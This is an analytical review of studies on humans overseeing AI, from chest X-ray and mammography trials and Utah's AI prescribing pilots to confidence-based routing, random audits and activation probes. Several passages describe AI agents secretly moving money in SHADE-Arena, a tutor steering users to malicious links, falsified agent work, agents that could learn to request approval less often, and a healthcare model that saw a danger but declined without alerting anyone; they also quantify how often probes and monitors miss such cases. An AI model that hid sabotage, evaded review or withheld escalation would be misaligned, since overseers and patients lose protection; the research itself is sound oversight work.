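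The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the chance that a patient with an abnormality is given a higher probability of having it than a patient without one. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's unaided opinion scored 0.88. The radiologists therefore knew something useful that the AI did not, and combining the two well would have beaten full automation.

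When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but were on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. They also took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the verdict by 4%. Offering some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they rated an abnormality as very unlikely, but uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was there. Someone who uses information correctly never does worse on average with more of it, since they can ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have made mistakes in combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

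### A model of the mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues describe those mistakes with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. In simplified notation, the model is

log(odds after seeing the AI) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(R).

R is the factor by which the AI's prediction changes the odds, d is the weight radiologists give to their own opinion, and b is the weight they give to the AI. Correct reasoning requires both weights to be 1 and R to include only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own knowledge.

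The radiologists departed from this in two ways. First, they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of full weight (an estimated 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own opinion). The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Second, they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe. Versions of the model in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted the data much worse.

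Two invented patients show how the mistakes interact. Suppose that 10% of all patients have a certain abnormality.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 40% | 20% |
| AI's prediction | 30% | 2% |
| Correct combined estimate | 33% | 9% |
| Estimate if the AI's evidence were independent and had full weight | 72% | 4% |
| Estimate with the measured weights | 50% | 16% |

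For patient A, a prediction of 30% looks like a warning because it is three times the usual rate of 10%. Taken as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by (0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90), or about 3.9. But the radiologist has already seen the faint shadow that raised the AI's prediction. Given that shadow, a prediction of only 30% might be mildly reassuring, and the correct multiplier in this example is assumed to be 0.75. The radiologist should lower their estimate from 40% to 33%, but raises it to 50%.

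For patient B, the AI is confident that nothing is wrong. The correct factor in the example is 0.4, which would lower the estimate from 20% to 9%. The radiologist lowers it only to 16%.

Giving the AI too little weight does not by itself make a radiologist's estimate worse, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. Counting shared evidence twice can move it in the wrong direction, as with patient A. Underweighting then limits the error, since full weight would have moved the estimate to 72%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire unless they also learn to account for the evidence they share with the AI.

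The real data contain both kinds of patient. In 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI's evidence as independent would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and there the predictions moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In 25.1%, it would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and radiologists moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, they could overshoot, and they ended up about 3 points further away. Across all readings, these effects nearly cancel out.

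Of the radiologists, 48% improved with the AI. According to follow-up analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. This counts against Malone's suggestion that people who are skilled at a task judge well when to trust an AI, at least among professionals doing the same job. Radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more, so self-knowledge seems to matter more than skill, as it did when people chose which pictures to delegate.

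### The best division of cases

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For every level of the AI's prediction, they chose the option with the lowest value of

m × V + C.

V is the expected loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed abnormalities. A false alarm counts about half as much as a missed abnormality, a ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' treatment recommendations. The dollar cost of one missed abnormality is m, and C is the cost of the reader's time, which they set at $10 for a radiologist and zero for the AI.

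A radiologist is worth paying for only if they reduce V by more than 10/m. If a missed abnormality costs $100, they must prevent the equivalent of more than 10 misses per 100 cases. That is almost impossible, because radiologists working alone lost the equivalent of only about 12 misses per 100 cases. If a miss costs $10,000, they need to prevent the equivalent of just over one miss per 1,000 cases.

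For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, but their share levels off at 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should still decide the other 49% even when misses are so expensive that the $10 hardly matters, because it is more accurate on those cases than a radiologist, with or without its help. Compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, the best division of cases leads to fewer costly mistakes and saves $4.90 per case.

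If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, then at a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases, and assisted radiologists would handle most of the rest. Assistance does badly because of how people use it, so training might change the result, but the study did not test that.

By these figures, letting the AI decide about half of the X-rays alone would be better than having a radiologist check every one with the AI's prediction in view. Full automation would be best only if a missed abnormality cost less than $100, which is implausible for most abnormalities a chest X-ray can reveal.

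Several features of the study limit how far hospitals can rely on the 51%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the division from past readings, and no hospital has put it into practice. They also treated each abnormality separately, but one X-ray can show many. If the AI is unsure about even one of them, a radiologist still has to open the image, and much of the saving disappears. Radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases might also read them differently.

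The AI's 49% share of cases also depends on the model's age. The radiologists' advantage came partly from the clinical history, which CheXpert could not read. A newer model that takes in the notes and laboratory results along with the image should probably handle a larger share. A hospital could still use the same method, but it would have to measure the best split again for each new model.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

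Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers behind the experiment, turned this idea into a proposal with the physician Eric Topol. Their editorial appeared in the Radiological Society of North America's journal *Radiology* in July 2025. In the society's summary, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says that current evidence favours neither fully integrated assistance nor complete automation. He and Topol argue in the editorial, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, that combining human and AI work in one process invites both automation neglect and automation bias.

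Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide the work between AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, for example by assembling the relevant medical history, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist can go first and let the AI write the report and suggest follow-up. Or a hospital can allocate cases so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. For example, an AI might clear normal scans by itself and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

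The experiment supports only the division of cases between AI and radiologists, because it did not test whether AI should prepare histories or write reports. Even that support is qualified, because the best division it found sent few cases to both. The proposal to have AI clear normal scans fits the data well, because the AI did best when it was confident that an abnormality was absent. It would also mean full automation for those patients, so no radiologist would be there to notice an abnormality that the AI had confidently missed. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure patient outcomes, and breast-screening programmes have begun to test AI on live patients.

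### Combining independent opinions by rule

The radiologists had useful knowledge that they lost when they mixed it with the AI's. Another solution is for people and AI to answer separately and a fixed rule to combine their answers, as the statistical formula did in the X-ray study. Berger and colleagues note that such combinations regularly outperform both the person and the AI.

The largest medical example is a study led by Nikolas Zöller, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. His team took more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for clinicians. They compared medical professionals' diagnoses with those of five large language models, more than 40,000 in all, then pooled answers to simulate groups with different mixes of members.

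Groups made up only of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI, and the best results came from combining several people with several models. Adding one model to a human group helped, as did adding one person to a group of models. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making different kinds of errors, since people often knew the diagnosis when the AI failed, and vice versa.

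The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three diagnosticians who are each right 60% of the time and err independently is right about 65% of the time. If there are so many possible diagnoses that two wrong answers never match, any two that agree must be right. The group is then right about 74% of the time if it picks at random when all three differ. Many experiments on advice used questions with only two possible answers, which leaves less room for this effect.

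This is the strongest evidence in medicine that people can improve on AI that is better than most of them, but no one in it was checking the AI's work. The human answers were valuable because people gave them without seeing the AI's. A reviewer who starts from the AI's diagnosis no longer gives an independent opinion and may repeat the AI's errors.

The study used written cases rather than patients, simulated the groups, and tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people have fewer to correct, and the mistakes that remain may be ones that doctors make too. The method is also expensive, because a hospital would have to pay at least one doctor to diagnose every patient from scratch. This takes more work than approving an AI's diagnosis and saves none of the labour that automation is supposed to save.

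## Checking facts and detecting deception with a stronger AI

People checking an AI that is better than they are at a task can improve accuracy only on the cases where it is wrong and they are right. Xu and colleagues studied tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as verifying facts and spotting deceptive behaviour, and found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. A system that tried to pass those items to people was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for people alone.

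The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources. Many tested factual knowledge, graduate-level science, logic or the reading of long stories. Another 306, from three sets, showed what an AI assistant had done and asked whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be steering a user towards a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does office work, such as paying invoices, and may also be pursuing a secret task, such as moving money to an unauthorised account.

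The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. More than 420 lay people recruited online judged the same items, and three to five of them answered each one.

### Routing by confidence

The researchers dropped one set of factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 634 of the remaining items to set the routing rules and 952 to test them, a separation that Jain and colleagues had not made. The basic rule worked as follows:

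1. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its most common answer counted as the AI's answer, and the average confidence behind that answer was its score.
2. The researchers calibrated the scores on the 634 items. If answers with a score of 90% were right only 70% of the time, for example, 90% became 70%.
3. For each type of task, they tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy.
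4. On the test items, the system used the AI's answer if its score reached the cut-off. Otherwise it used the answer that most people had given.

This rule scored 69.2%, and two variants that also considered people's confidence scored 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone was four items out of 952. If the true gain is that small, a study of this size would detect it only about 5% of the time, roughly as often as it would find an effect if there were none. The study therefore can't show whether routing helped slightly or not at all, but it gives a much firmer estimate of how rarely people could have helped.

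| Who was right | Items | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| AI only | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| People only | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

Perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. One obstacle was that the AI was more skilled than the people. When only one side was right, it was the AI 76% of the time, so handing a case to a person was more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. People were also wrong on 71% of the items that the AI got wrong. The AI was least confident about the items that nobody got right, so low confidence mostly indicated a question that was hard for people too.

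The routing sent people only 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the AI got wrong. Since the number of correct answers rose by only four, the routing must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong ones. Even the best cut-off chosen with hindsight would have reached only 69.5%.

### Confidence that carries no information

On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was useless for routing. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

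Across a sample of 191 items from all the tasks, the best of the 39 methods for estimating confidence had an AUROC of 0.81. On the deception tasks, every method scored about 0.50, which is no better than chance, and calibration cannot fix this. In the image-sorting experiment, where referral reached 87%, low confidence scores did point to the AI's errors, but on SHADE-Arena, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time and its confidence stayed high.

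Some of those confident errors may have been correct judgments. The SHADE-Arena labels record whether the secret task succeeded, so an agent that tried to sabotage its work but failed is labeled innocent. Shi and colleagues, who reused these transcripts, found one in which the agent had leaked data just as the AI judge described, even though the judge was wrong according to the label.

SHADE-Arena also had the largest gap between the AI alone and perfect routing, at 21.9 percentage points. Much of that gap may be luck. The AI was wrong on 42.2% of the test transcripts, and people were right on 42.2%. If their answers were unrelated, people would be right where the AI was wrong on about 17.8% of transcripts (0.422 × 0.422), and no routing rule can pick out lucky guesses. Both the AI and people did worse than calling every transcript suspicious, which would have been right about 67% of the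 time.

Hidden Agenda is better evidence that people can improve on the AI's judgment. People were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%), and the two made different mistakes. People noticed social manipulation, such as coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases to people or the AI by type of threat. Shi and colleagues tried this by giving an AI router written rules based on such patterns. On eight sets of safety-related questions, the router was on average about one point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It was about five points more accurate on one deception set and seven points less accurate on questions about cultural knowledge.

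### Two kinds of help

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's answers on the items where the AI was least confident. On the 122 such items in the test set, an unassisted person was right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. They improved by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The two gains have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the study doesn't firmly establish that they differ. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

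The later experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the same worry, since offering people alternatives did little to help them notice the AI's mistake. The experiment showed three candidate answers in random order. On a lie-detection task, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

In the other condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine smaller ones and answered them. People had to supply answers wherever its confidence was below 0.8, and the AI then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on questions that need several separate look-ups and from 38% to 63% on long stories, but fell from 50% to 8% on graduate-level science. Each figure comes from 20 items or fewer.

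Splitting the deception tasks into smaller questions led to wrong final answers on all 17, although unassisted people had got 9 right and the AI 14. In one conversation, a tutor discussing gardening was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI split the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

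The instructions were partly at fault for this, and better ones may fix it. Shi and colleagues made the AI explain how each smaller question related to the purpose of the check. With these explanations, people were right on 72% of SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with about 61% for a different group working unaided. But the AI also scored 72% alone, so people still added nothing to its accuracy.

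### Fact-checking, where people did add something

Jain and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. They took 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of five or six people.

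The referral rule gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the majority vote on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences, which accounts for the whole rise to 89.3%. At the speed people worked, those votes took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each error removed.

On the hardest items in Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the majority vote was no better than the AI (35.2% against 37.7%).

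Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the referred sentences, and only one reliably improved accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help. They did better where the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further where the AI was right but led to more mistakes where it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

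With evidence-only help and majority votes, the whole system reached 91.3%. Some of the last two points probably came from practice, because people who had taken part before could join that round. In a later round, unassisted people had become much better at the task, and the system reached 90.3% by referring cases to them. The evidence no longer helped measurably, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

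Two later studies included questions from a set called FACTS Search, which ask for a fact rather than a verdict on a sentence. Together with the first study, they show how the benefit depends on the AI:

| Study | AI | AI alone | People alone | Best referral rule | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Google's fact-checker | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% | 1.6 |
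| Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% | 5.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 80.4% | 89.6% | 0.4 |

The last two rows use the same questions and the same human answers. Adding those answers raised accuracy by five points when the AI was about as accurate as the people, but by almost nothing when the AI was nine points more accurate than they were. Newer models have since surpassed both AIs.

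Across their eight task sets, Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and kind of help. On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI, even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results.

These studies probably overstate how often people can correct an AI in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for tasks that were difficult for AI. Shi and colleagues accepted only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. They reviewed more than forty candidates and most often rejected them because AI already did too well. On one rejected task, finding hidden backdoors in code, the AI was right 95.8% of the time.

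Still, in the same study, people's errors overlapped less with either model's than the two models' errors did with each other. If each case had gone to whichever judge would get it right, a model paired with people would have been right at least 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the two models paired together. The participants in all three studies were lay people, and specialists might correct more errors on technical material.

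Jain and colleagues also argue that people will always be the authority on human preferences. This is true of a person's own preferences, but a reviewer usually judges on someone else's behalf. When Shi and colleagues asked which of two AI replies another user had preferred, groups of three people were right 46% of the time and Sonnet was right 53% of the time, though neither the groups nor Sonnet saw the earlier conversation.

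### When the AI selects its own reviews

When referral is used for oversight, if people see only the cases on which an AI reports doubt, the AI determines which of its outputs people review. This is reasonable for honest mistakes made with low confidence, as in the fact-checking study. It is weak protection against confident errors, and weaker still against errors the AI conceals.

The data include many errors that the AI made confidently. One task set asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. On one group of these tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. A router that compared how consistently people and Sonnet answered left Sonnet with 39 unsafe tasks on which people would have corrected it, because Sonnet's five answers to each task agreed. On the three task sets about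 unsafe actions and deception, three routing methods all missed the same useful human corrections, about 59% of the total. On the other five sets, the share that all three missed was only 3 or 4%.

In these experiments, the AI was judging other systems' behaviour, or instructions given to them, and had no incentive to hide its doubts. A deployed agent that decides when to ask for approval is judging its own behaviour. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this arrangement mathematically. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the outcome only if the AI asks, because nobody can watch every decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds that only the AI has information about how good its proposal is. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks without interruption could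 learn to ask less often than it should, and the person would see only a drop in requests.

An AI may recognise a problem without alerting a person. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that received a request to give a patient potassium, although a new test result suggested the patient's level was already too high. The model named the danger, then declined the request with 95% confidence instead of alerting anyone. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models differ widely in when they hand decisions to people. Telling the models what errors and human labour cost made no difference by itself, but it helped when reasoning models also had more time to think. An organisation therefore can't assume that a new model will refer the same cases to people as the old one did.

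### Random audits and separate detectors

One remedy is to review some cases at random, whatever the AI reports. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked data that an AI had taken from clinical trial documents. They reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random, and agreed with the AI on 35 of the 40 and on all 24. The random result is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if the AI's error rate were 12%, a random sample of 24 items would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

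Rare errors need far larger samples. Let u be the share of serious errors among the cases the AI keeps, and d the catch rate, which an organisation can estimate by planting known errors. The number of random audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is about

n = 3 / (u × d).

If one case in 1,000 contains a serious error and reviewers catch half of those they see, the organisation needs about 6,000 random audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Random audits can reveal that an AI's confidence has become misleading, but they prevent few errors. Auditing 1% of cases at that catch rate would prevent one error in 200.

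Reviewing larger samples of unflagged cases can catch more of the errors that the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the United States' food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review. The extra reviews could also find kinds of error that the AI never flags.

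*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) looks for rules that keep the long-run error rate below a target with as few audits as possible, even if the AI adapts to earlier audits by changing its confidence. But this approach relies on the assumption that an audit always removes the error, and a low average error rate gives little protection if one missed error is catastrophic.

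Another remedy is to let a separate detector choose which cases a person reviews. Many detectors are probes, small programs that read a language model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. These probes need little extra computation because the model produces this activity anyway, and they could send a serious case to a person however confident the AI is.

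Probes can also help detect deception. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), earlier comparisons between probes and monitors that read only a model's output gave mixed results, and one study found probes ineffective on models with a hidden goal. The paper's own probes, trained on more varied falsehoods, worked well on such models.

*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of a Gemini agent's work through a different model and used a probe to read that model's activity, so the probe did not need access to the agent itself. It separated falsified from honest work with an AUROC of 0.979. But when the probe was set to flag 2% of neutral steps, it caught only 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

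Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 whole cases, of which 10 were falsified. At the 2% setting, reviewers would receive about 200 honest cases and six falsified ones. With random selection, they would need to review about 6,000 cases to include six falsified ones. The other four falsified cases would still not be reviewed at the 2% setting, and reviewers would have to recognise the six they received. On SHADE-Arena, groups of lay people working unaided were right 42% of the time in one study and about 61% in the other.

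## Human review in mammography screening and AI prescribing

In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram that an AI rated as high-risk, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The trial is good evidence for reducing human review, but not for ending it. In Utah, doctors check every prescription an AI issues to its first patients, then fewer as the number of patients grows. Utah plans to reduce review further than the Swedish trial did, based on much weaker evidence.

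### Sorting mammograms by risk score

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could replace part of that work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to screening by two radiologists without AI.

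In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, while others developed afterwards. They tend to be aggressive, so a screening programme should have as few as possible.

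| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is as good as the old one or acceptably close. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met this standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction reported in headlines could be due to chance.

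The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so the sensitivity percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. This matches the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

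AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared after screening, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, since most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

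AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Using one reader for every mammogram would have reduced it by 50%, so only about one mammogram in eight can have had a second reader. AI can evidently replace most second readers without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers.

### The last human reader

In the trial by Gommers and colleagues, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore did not test whether AI can replace the first reader too, and it can't establish whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI.

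The trial also combined sorting with advice. The extra cancers may have been found because of the AI's marks, because the riskiest mammograms had two readers, or both. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Marks may work better than predictions because a radiologist can look again at a marked spot and judge it directly. Testing sorting and marks separately would show how much each contributes.

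Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced radiologists might get better or worse results.

Once every mammogram has only one reader, a programme can save much more work only by having no radiologist read some of them. In an invented example, suppose radiologists stopped reading the 25,000 mammograms with the lowest AI scores, and would have found five cancers among them. At $10 a reading, the figure Agarwal and colleagues used for chest X-rays, those readings would cost $250,000, or $50,000 per cancer found. If the radiologists also recalled 0.5% of the healthy women, about 125 women would have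 unnecessary tests. A health service could reasonably decide either to keep these readings or to drop them.

It would first have to know how many cancers the radiologist would find, which even a trial as large as MASAI might not show. Five more interval cancers would be a rise of about 5% on the 93 in the group without AI, and MASAI could not rule out even a rise of 18%.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

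Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), runs for twelve months, is explicitly not an endorsement, and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm the AI causes.

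Nolla's pilot follows an earlier one with the company Doctronic, whose AI has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. It covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances. The procedure is set out in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against a prescription database.
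2. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
3. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the AI approves it. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, the AI must pass it to a physician.

Both pilots reduce review in stages:

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
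| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

In Doctronic's last stage, the AI refers difficult cases to physicians, and physicians audit a random sample of the rest. A pharmacist still handles every prescription and can see that an AI issued it and send it to a physician. This safeguard is useful, but the pharmacist did not take the patient's history and may have no reason to suspect an error.

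Before a stage can end, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety as well as reach the required number of patients, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists measures of safety, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The physician Eric Bressman objects to this kind of arrangement in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), writing that companies define their own benchmarks and deploy with a promise to study performance later.

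Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, published on 24 November, that would set permanent rules in Utah. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first stage of each pilot gives every patient meaningful review.

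### Physicians' objections and the first results

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, argued that every refill requires a clinical decision because a patient may need a different dose, have new side effects or be taking a drug that no longer works. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to continue the pilot's first stage, but it doesn't support moving to the next one.

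Doctronic counters in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects may be more careful than current practice, even if it is less careful than the board's ideal. The AI should be compared with what happens to patients now, including those who run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor. The pilot has no comparison group that would allow this. The state AI office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports anecdotes about more thorough histories but no robust evidence of benefit so far.

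Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

Out of 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician questioned nine, and the second agreed with the AI on about six of them. If the second physician was always right, review stopped three doubtful renewals and delayed six sound ones. That increases the number of errors under the review formula, but review may still be worthwhile if a doubtful renewal does more than twice as much harm as a delay. With some drugs, both can be serious. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner, for instance, may have a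 stroke.

The 97% figure is more favorable to the AI than the 91% figure, partly because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. An unsuitable renewal counts against the AI only if both physicians question it. If each physician would question half of all unsuitable renewals, independently of the other, only a quarter would count against the AI.

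The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The state has begun an independent review. In a letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It warns of automation bias among reviewers and opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It also wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, which agreement rates may not reveal.

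The main weakness of the Utah evidence compared with MASAI is that it relies on reported harm. In MASAI, Swedish researchers followed women for two years and counted the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. Utah requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, and after about three months the state had received no reports of serious incidents. But a patient who bleeds after an unsuitable renewal may never connect the two, or may tell a hospital rather than Doctronic.

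### What a run of error-free cases shows

Suppose physicians review n patients' prescriptions and find no errors. If the AI errs at rate p and the reviewers catch every error, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors in n patients falls to 5%, and it is roughly 3/n. After 100 patients without an error, the bound is about 3%, because an AI with a 3% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors in that many patients.

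If the catch rate is d, the bound rises to 3/(n × d), which is the formula for random audits solved for the error rate.

| Patients reviewed without an error | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 (Nolla, end of full review) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, end of full review) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

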